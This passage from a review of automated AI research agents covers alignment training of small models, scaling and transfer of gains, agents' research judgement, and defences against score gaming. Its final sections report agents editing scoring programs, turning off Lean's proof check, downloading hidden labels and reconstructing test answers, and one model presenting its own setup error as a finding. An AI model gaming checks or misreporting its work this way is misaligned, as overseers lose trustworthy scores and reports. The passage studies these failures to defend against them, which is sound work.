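| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that solved one benchmark completely and ignored the other would score 0.5 with an ordinary mean but zero with a geometric mean.

Anthropic also released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which gives the score of the winning method for each behaviour. The last column shows how much larger a second model was, on which the researchers later repeated the training:

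| Behaviour | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States falsehoods under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
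| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and their search took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher was paid $150.

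However, the researchers submitted a written idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The geometric mean makes this difference matter more, because an idea that fails on a single benchmark scores zero and only the agents could repair it and try again. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is good evidence that quick feedback is valuable, but weaker evidence that the agents started with better ideas.

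In 30 further runs, agents that began from a researcher's proposal did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar methods.

### Did the models lose other abilities?

A model that refuses every request would pass many safety tests, so Chen and colleagues also measured general ability on samples from MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions). They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's.

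This check was fairly weak. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, it could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, although the appendices to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* show that IFEval scores fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. The method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K.

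None of the ten IFEval drops was statistically clear by itself. But if the changes were independent and equally likely to go up or down, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. So the training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods.

### Would one benchmark have been enough?

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied one chosen method per behaviour to the larger models in the table, and the gains held. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models did better on almost every behaviour and conversation length.

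To find out why, the researchers repeated the search for prompt injection with only one benchmark in the score. The winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model did worse than before training. They did the same for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but each team's winner changed the average score by less than 0.03 on the refusal benchmarks that team hadn't seen.

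With jailbreaks, part of the reason is that refusing more often raises the score. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed a separate check for this closed 28.6%. The same conflict appeared when agents worked on ten behaviours together in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 out of 100 but failed the refusal check, and the best attempt that passed reached 21.6.

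Even with several benchmarks, moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may add little. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. Selecting lucky results would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two behaviours, so they can't rule out slow improvement.

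They also had agents work directly on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

This result is better than the half point on Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agents could adapt their work to the model, whereas the earlier team applied a finished method to a new model. However, the tasks were different. The 65% is also less reliable than the results on small models because it comes from the same kind of audit that the agents were optimising. The study didn't test whether any of these gains would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

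### Can an agent's gains help other models?

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether gains transfer between models, using AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent's code. They selected its rewrites using Gemini 3 Flash, then also ran the first and last versions of the agent with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, the gains carried over to both models. Gemini 3 Flash with the last version scored 1,858, more than Fable 5 with the first version (1,796) on the same budget. On MLE-Bench, the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error.

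In PostTrainBench, agents trained each model for one benchmark, and the results were mostly well below those of the developer's own version. *Athanor* (2026) reports that a team of agents turned a base model into a single general-purpose model about as good as the developer's release. This result held on a set of tests kept out of the search. The agents mainly recombined known methods, which may have helped with transfer because those methods had already worked on other models. They also used public data, much of which the publishers had generated with stronger models. The agents checked the format of this data but rarely its accuracy.

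### From small training runs to large ones

Agents usually test ideas on small models to keep each attempt cheap. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes three substitutions that researchers make to save money: training a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion, fine-tuning on mathematics instead of adding it to pretraining, and measuring loss instead of task performance. Each may change the result, and showing that findings from small experiments hold at a larger scale requires at least a few larger experiments.

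Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested whether gains carry over to longer training. Their agents started from Karpathy's autoresearch code and ran ten-minute experiments with nine separate goals, such as using less memory or fewer parameters. A new search then combined the discoveries to improve the model's quality, and the researchers trained the result from scratch for an hour. Its held-out loss was 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original program at nearly the same model size. Its training loss was also lower for the same amount of data and for the same amount of compute. The gains therefore persisted when training time increased sixfold, though the experiment didn't include a larger model.

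Gains often shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best of them, including the speedrun's Muon, trained a model of 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast.

Many of the larger speedups in earlier papers came from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. Developers had claimed that their new optimisers were twice as fast as AdamW, but Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could double AdamW's speed in a recipe that many of those papers had used. An agent that starts from a weak script can make the same mistake, and its improvement will then disappear when a developer applies it to a well-tuned script.

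Short runs can also give the wrong ranking. According to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the optimiser Sophia can beat AdamW in runs of 8,000 steps but falls well behind in longer ones. Loss curves may also cross near the end of training, when the learning rate comes down, so stopping both runs early can reverse the ranking.

Researchers can sometimes restore a gain that shrinks in larger models by finding what suppresses it. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training with smaller random weights lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The paper traces the difference to two aspects of the larger model's design: a small constant in the normalisation layers, which hid the effect of the smaller weights, and a tendency for attention to concentrate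 on the first token. Removing both problems restored the gain.

Muon's shrinking advantage may have a remedy too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tests a version called MuonH, which keeps the overall size of weight matrices constant during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, MuonH was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

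### Do changes to a model's design survive?

At Tencent, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 published changes to the Transformer. They used the same data and training settings throughout and measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes brought a clear improvement after allowing for the number of tests. The researchers then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of them:

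| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick (sets small attention weights to zero) | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm (moves some normalisation layers) | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm (normalises the inputs to attention) | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU (also changes the activation function) | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Sigmoid attention (scores each position separately) | −16.1 | −18.0 |

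Softpick and HybridNorm were the two clear improvements at the smaller size. But HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, at about the same point in training. The likely cause is a known instability that gets worse with more layers, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

The seven promising changes that completed training at the larger size all still helped, but their ranking changed. QK-Norm with GeGLU, whose gain at the smaller size was within the noise, ranked first at the larger one. This suggests that small experiments predict whether a change helps more reliably than how much it helps. Most of the results come from a single run, and the team didn't tune the settings for each change, so some changes might have done better with tuning.

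With sigmoid attention, held-out loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but accuracy fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. An agent that judges changes by loss might accept that small rise in exchange for faster training, without noticing the large drop in ability.

### Gains that small experiments miss

Some changes help more at larger scales, so a search on small models may reject or undervalue them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run.

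Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as newer activation functions and positional encodings, gave small gains that stayed about the same at every scale. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to Transformers and the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. If those extrapolations are right, the many small, dependable gains that agents find most easily have historically mattered less than a few large ones.

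Wen and colleagues expect a similar problem in alignment research. In their weak-to-strong experiments, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were too weak, but they might work on stronger models.

### Better small experiments

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models are more informative than people tend to think, if researchers tune them thoroughly. Small models are very sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% with 134 million.

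Suppose that an agent compares two designs by trying 16 random settings for each. At the smaller size, the chance of finding at least one good setting for a design is 1 − 0.921^16, or 73%. The chance of finding one for both designs is 54%, so in nearly half of such comparisons at least one design would look worse than it is. At the larger size, the chance for both is 99%. (This assumes that the percentages apply to both designs.)

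Lourie and colleagues couldn't fit a reliable scaling law when they tried 16 settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. That much tuning is practical with small models, because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million. The work is also repetitive and quickly produces a numerical score, so it suits research agents well.

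With careful tuning, the scaling laws predicted the loss of models about ten times larger, but extrapolating further magnified small errors. The method also works only when the training data stays the same, because changing the data alters the link between loss and ability. Small experiments are therefore least reliable for testing changes to the data. These changes may matter most, since Patel and Han found that better data has contributed more than better models to recent progress in pretraining.

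Agents are also not yet good at choosing which small experiments to run. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight agent systems could predict the results of large training runs from smaller ones, using 30 cases that a standard scaling law fits poorly. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When the agents received all the small-scale results at the start, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose the experiments themselves within a compute budget, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57.

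## Does skill at scored tasks extend to research that has no score?

Some parts of research give no quick score, such as choosing which experiments to run, deciding which problems matter, and judging whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake in the setup. Agents have become good at the parts that a program can check. People disagree about whether they are becoming good at the rest, and the answer affects how much of AI research can be automated.

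### Lambert's case that automated research is too narrow

Lambert made the sceptical case in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay for his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepts that agents can lower a model's test loss, and he expects them to take over much of the engineering and then routine model research, including some choices of architecture. But building a leading model means pursuing many goals at once, which he considers a very different skill from improving one metric. He thinks the best researchers are those who make many ideas work together.

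Lambert estimates, from experience rather than measurement, that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model on other tasks. A simple example shows why these last gains are hard. If a change has an independent 5% chance of harming each of 20 other abilities, it leaves all 20 intact only 36% of the time.

Evidence from the transfer experiments is mixed. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten behaviours together, the best attempt that passed the refusal check scored less than half as high as the best attempt overall. But the agents in *Athanor* produced a general-purpose model about as good as the developer's own release.

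A task with many goals can still have a score. If a developer can say how much of one ability is worth giving up for another, a formula can combine them, as the geometric mean did for Chen and colleagues. Lambert's argument is stronger where nobody can write such a formula. He points to a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that make people more productive, and notes that scaling laws predict a lower loss but don't show that the lower loss will be more valuable.

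Lambert also recalls the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022. AutoML used methods such as Bayesian optimisation to search for better architectures and settings, but it never changed his job. He concedes that language models will do more than AutoML did, so the precedent is little more than a reason for caution.

Adding agents should bring diminishing returns too. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

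overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is the factor by which it speeds up. If agents did half of a project 100 times as fast and people did the other half at the old pace, the whole project would go only 1.98 times as fast.

### The case that judgement is improving too

METR's latest tests give some support to the view that skill at scored tasks extends to research that has no score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the tasks that models can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. They found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

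One of those tasks was to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. But METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so an evaluation presumably didn't have to be useful to meet the bar. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

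Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics confuse models being worse at a task with models not improving quickly at it. One example is LMCA, which tests how closely models' scores for over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety match experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

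Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. AI-generated books now earn about 10% of book revenue, but that doesn't show they are well written. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the forecasting group AI Futures Project (2026) moved its forecasts much earlier. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast depends on that estimate being accurate.

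Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate of this kind for Anthropic. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up that continues today. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

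Cotra then works out how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each had contributed half, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling software progress without running more experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

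The table repeats the calculation across METR's interval. The last column uses Amdahl's law to find the largest share of the original work that could still go at the old pace:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Researchers' speed | Work still at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | At most 39% |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | At most 11% |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | At most 4% |

Cotra's own estimate is about ten times, because ideas also get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If these figures are right, agents must be helping with nearly everything researchers do, including much of the work that Lambert expects to remain a bottleneck. At the low end of METR's interval, agents could be giving no help with over a third of the work, so the interval is consistent with both Lambert's view and Cotra's.

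The public evidence also comes from scored tests. The measure of progress is AECI, a benchmark index, which could rise twice as fast without an equal improvement in unscored work. METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors found most informative. Outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence concerned judgement.

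Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two sides in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. Data could settle one point on which they disagree with Todd. Todd expects open-ended skills to lag by a couple of years, whereas a growing chasm means that the lag is getting longer.

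### Three explanations for a gap

A low score on open-ended work can have several causes. Agents may lack a skill that current training methods don't produce. The graders may be so inconsistent that even excellent work gets mediocre marks. Or training could teach the skill, but developers haven't yet aimed at it. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | As models get better at benchmarks | With more careful grading | With training or feedback aimed at the task |
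|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Little improvement | The gap remains | Little improvement |
| Noisy grading | Scores move up and down without a clear trend | The gap shrinks | Measured scores change little |
| Untargeted training | Uneven improvement, depending on each developer's priorities | The gap remains | Fast improvement |

### Code that passes its tests

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from software. SWE-bench Verified tests an agent's solutions to real problems from open-source projects. In practice, a project's maintainers read a proposed change before merging it into the shared code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

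The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this noise in the grading, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

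The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be between 42% and 62%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. But the result was similar when METR counted any change that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this easier standard, so noisy grading is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

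Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these faults. Human developers also usually revise their work after a review, which the agents had no chance to do. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit.

The differences between models also suggest that training matters. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Quality and correctness improved at different times and to different degrees at each company, as one would expect if they depend on what developers reward.

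The study can't show whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, with a standard error of 5.5. Among the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

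### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The main results of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

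If success on the shorter tasks rose steadily, agents in October did about as well on the longer tasks as they had on the shorter ones in early July. On this measure, agents need only about three more months to do as well on tasks twice as long.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. A program can check much of what serving code has to do, including its speed and whether it gives the right output, so the lack of a score probably doesn't explain the low rate. The code may be harder or take longer to write, or the agents may have had less practice with it.

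These figures are limited evidence of judgement, because OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks and may have kept the most open-ended work for themselves. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning remained a small part of what the agents did, and most of their work was coding, evaluation, monitoring and troubleshooting. Success rates may also understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

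### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested this more directly by grading models on work that its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for human employees. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the test.

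A model can score 65% and still complete few tasks. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95%, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a steady improvement in the average score could produce a sudden rise in the number of completed tasks.

Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Noisy grading can't explain a mistake like this. An experienced researcher would probably suspect the setup first, and an agent that doesn't will build later experiments on a false result.

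In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ by 17 points on real work.

If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points between versions and OpenAI's didn't improve. That is hard to explain if current methods can't produce the skill, so differences in training are a more likely cause. But the test covers only a few kinds of work at one organisation, and Epoch AI may have changed some tasks between the two rounds.

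The test also leaves out some successes. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI drops tasks once models can do them, the results will keep showing that no task has been automated.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, is even harder to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, versus an estimated 77% for people.

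Even the 60% score may be luck. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of 5.2 points, so 60% is just under two standard errors above chance. Luck also tends to raise the highest of several scores. If ten models guessed independently, their highest score would average 58%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score would have to fall below about 40% to be clearly worse than guessing.

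Disagreement among experts lowers everyone's score, but it can't explain this gap. Suppose that the 77% is how often two experts agree, and that each expert picks the truly better proposal with probability a, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives a = 0.87, so each expert would be right 87% of the time. A model that agrees with such an expert 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. Correcting for noise widens the gap between people and the best model from 17 points to 23.

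Todd cites a different benchmark, TASTEval, on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. TASTEval gives a model a goal, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular task, and the model designs experiments to reach it. The model scores higher if it needs less computing power, and a computer can measure the result. TASTE may measure a different part of taste, because the model has to judge whether the goal and the plan are worthwhile.

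The contrast fits the idea that models improve first where results are measurable. It leaves open whether they could learn the other kind of taste, because neither result shows what would happen if a developer trained a model on thousands of expert choices.

### Whole research projects

Small tests may miss skills that matter over a whole project, so some researchers ask agents to produce complete papers. One way to judge these papers is to submit them to a conference whose reviewers don't know an AI wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) points out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 40 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted.

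The paper proposes *shadow evaluations* instead. Researchers with an unpublished paper give an agent their research question, without their findings, and then assess what it produces. The agent can't have seen the answer in its training data, the graders know the problem unusually well, and the evaluation needs no automatic score. It also resembles how agents would speed up research in practice, with a scientist handing over a project and deciding whether the result is useful.

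Shadow evaluations need unpublished papers and willing authors, which limits the sample, and the paper covers only two case studies. Authors may also favour answers that resemble their own, so a good but different approach could get a low mark. Because people choose the question, the method doesn't test whether an agent can find a problem worth studying.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) covers that earlier step, with agents that chose their own questions. Two AI models reviewed five of the finished papers, twice each. Their average ratings, on what appears to be a five-point scale, were:

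| Quality | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clarity | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, a smaller and usually less selective meeting, but Muse was less sure. Neither clearly recommended any for a main conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. The agents apparently chose questions they could answer correctly but whose answers would reveal little. However, the reviewers were language models, and TASTE gives a reason to doubt their judgement of research.

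An automatic score doesn't make a whole project easy. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives an agent the data, scoring code and earlier methods from each of five published AI papers, but not the paper's own method. An agent running GPT-5 improved on the earlier methods in only one of 15 attempts. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so newer agents may do much better. But the result shows that some long projects fail because the research is hard, not because there is no score.

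### Can training teach judgement?

Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree. If experts can eventually tell good work from bad, developers can train models on their verdicts, although this takes longer than running tests. Models may also transfer skills from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are not. But progress on WeirdML apparently didn't speed up as it did on Epoch AI's other measures, so this transfer may be weak even when the new task has an automatic score.

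Disagreement among experts may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If each expert is right 87% of the time, 13% of the labels are wrong. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors at that rate barely affected training on programming problems. Errors that experts share would do more harm. For instance, if most reviewers prefer fashionable topics, a model trained on their choices will learn to propose such topics.

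A bigger problem is that expert verdicts are slow to collect. A developer could use a model as the judge, but Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work. That error is consistent, so training could reinforce it.

Todd suggests that more efficient learning algorithms could get around these limits by letting models learn judgement from fewer examples. Finding such algorithms may itself be a verifiable task, which AI could complete in as little as a year. Pachocki hopes for an avalanche of advances in pretraining for a similar reason.

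Lambert doubts that better hill-climbing will produce changes of this size, such as models that keep learning after training. A computer can check whether a finished algorithm works, but an early version of a good idea may score worse than an old method that people have tuned for years. An agent that keeps only immediate improvements would discard the new idea. It would need a reason to trust the idea before the score improved in order to keep working on it.

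## What makes a score harder to raise without real improvement?

Developers can't build a perfect proxy for real ability, but they can block particular ways of raising a score without doing the task. No single remedy blocks them all, and some remedies take a lot of computing time or reject legitimate work.

### Keep the scorer out of reach

An agent that can edit the scoring program can give itself any score it likes. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested two defences on three machine-learning tasks. One computes the score with a clean copy of the scoring program, which the agent can't change. The other blocks access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker tried to get around them in every run:

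| Defence | Editing the scorer | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always worked | Always worked |
| Clean scorer | Never worked | Always worked |
| Blocked test data | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both | Never worked | Never worked |

Atinafu and Cohen also ran ordinary agents, with no instructions to cheat. These agents edited the scorer in about half the runs and never tried to read the test data. The clean scorer cut successful tampering from 50% of runs to none, but the median run took 25–31% longer. The agents used small open models, and any edit to the scoring script counted as tampering, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how often current agents cheat.

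*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) keeps the answers in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment. Another agent then checks the submitted code for stored answers and for forbidden calls to stronger models.

Audits are still useful because a sealed scorer can work exactly as instructed and still give full marks to a bad result. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, the proof-checking language. Its submission included a setting that turned off Lean's central check, so the scorer accepted an invalid proof when it rebuilt the project. In the other, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and submitted them in the required format.

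Zheng and colleagues compared six standard ways of isolating an evaluation. Running the scorer in a separate environment removed most of the ways an agent could interfere with the score. None of the six fixed a weak definition of success or a scorer that awards credit when something goes wrong.

### Why hidden data is not enough

Held-out data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work on that data. BAITBENCH's held-out sets revealed cheating because Prasad and colleagues had planted the shortcuts themselves and could leave them out of those sets. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut will usually include it in both the visible and the held-out data.

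Shao and colleagues give an example from causal discovery, the task of working out which variables in a data set cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. With ten variables, the column order therefore rules out one direction for each of the 45 pairs. A method that relied on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

Hidden data from the same program would have the same order, so the hidden score would rise too. Shuffling the columns removes the shortcut, but a developer has to notice the pattern first. In the weak-to-strong study, the shortcut of giving the most common answer still worked on unfamiliar test data for the same reason.

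### Show the agent less of the score

Every score gives an agent some information about the hidden data. Shao and colleagues cite a case from EdgeBench, another benchmark, in which an agent received the error on each test case and used more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers. This inflated its score by 0.835.

A developer can reduce the leak by returning a single bit, which tells the agent only whether an attempt beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this to limit how far the measured accuracy can be from the true accuracy:

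margin = √(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of test examples, N is the number of different sequences of feedback the agent could have received, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose the agent makes up to 50 attempts and stops after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million sequences. With 5,000 test examples and a 5% chance of error split equally among the seven improvements, the margin for the last one is 4.7 percentage points. Using four times as many examples would halve this margin.

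In Bertran and colleagues' experiments on eight data sets, Claude agents that received one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that received full scores, or slightly better. But the agents with full scores didn't overfit either, so the experiments don't show that the restriction prevented overfitting. The guarantee also covers only overfitting to the particular test examples. If a shortcut works throughout the data, as the column order did, one-bit feedback is enough for an agent to find it.

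Developers can also cap the number of submissions, although Wen and colleagues found that only very strict caps helped. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's post about its research projects, discusses a run that suggests one reason. Claude had 20 submissions and was told not to overfit, but its last 13 used the same algorithm with different random seeds.

An easier precaution is to let the agent use its score freely, then test the chosen design once on new data. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) did this for a design that sets transmission power in a mobile network. The final test corrects the reported result but cannot change which design the search chose.

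### Add a second metric

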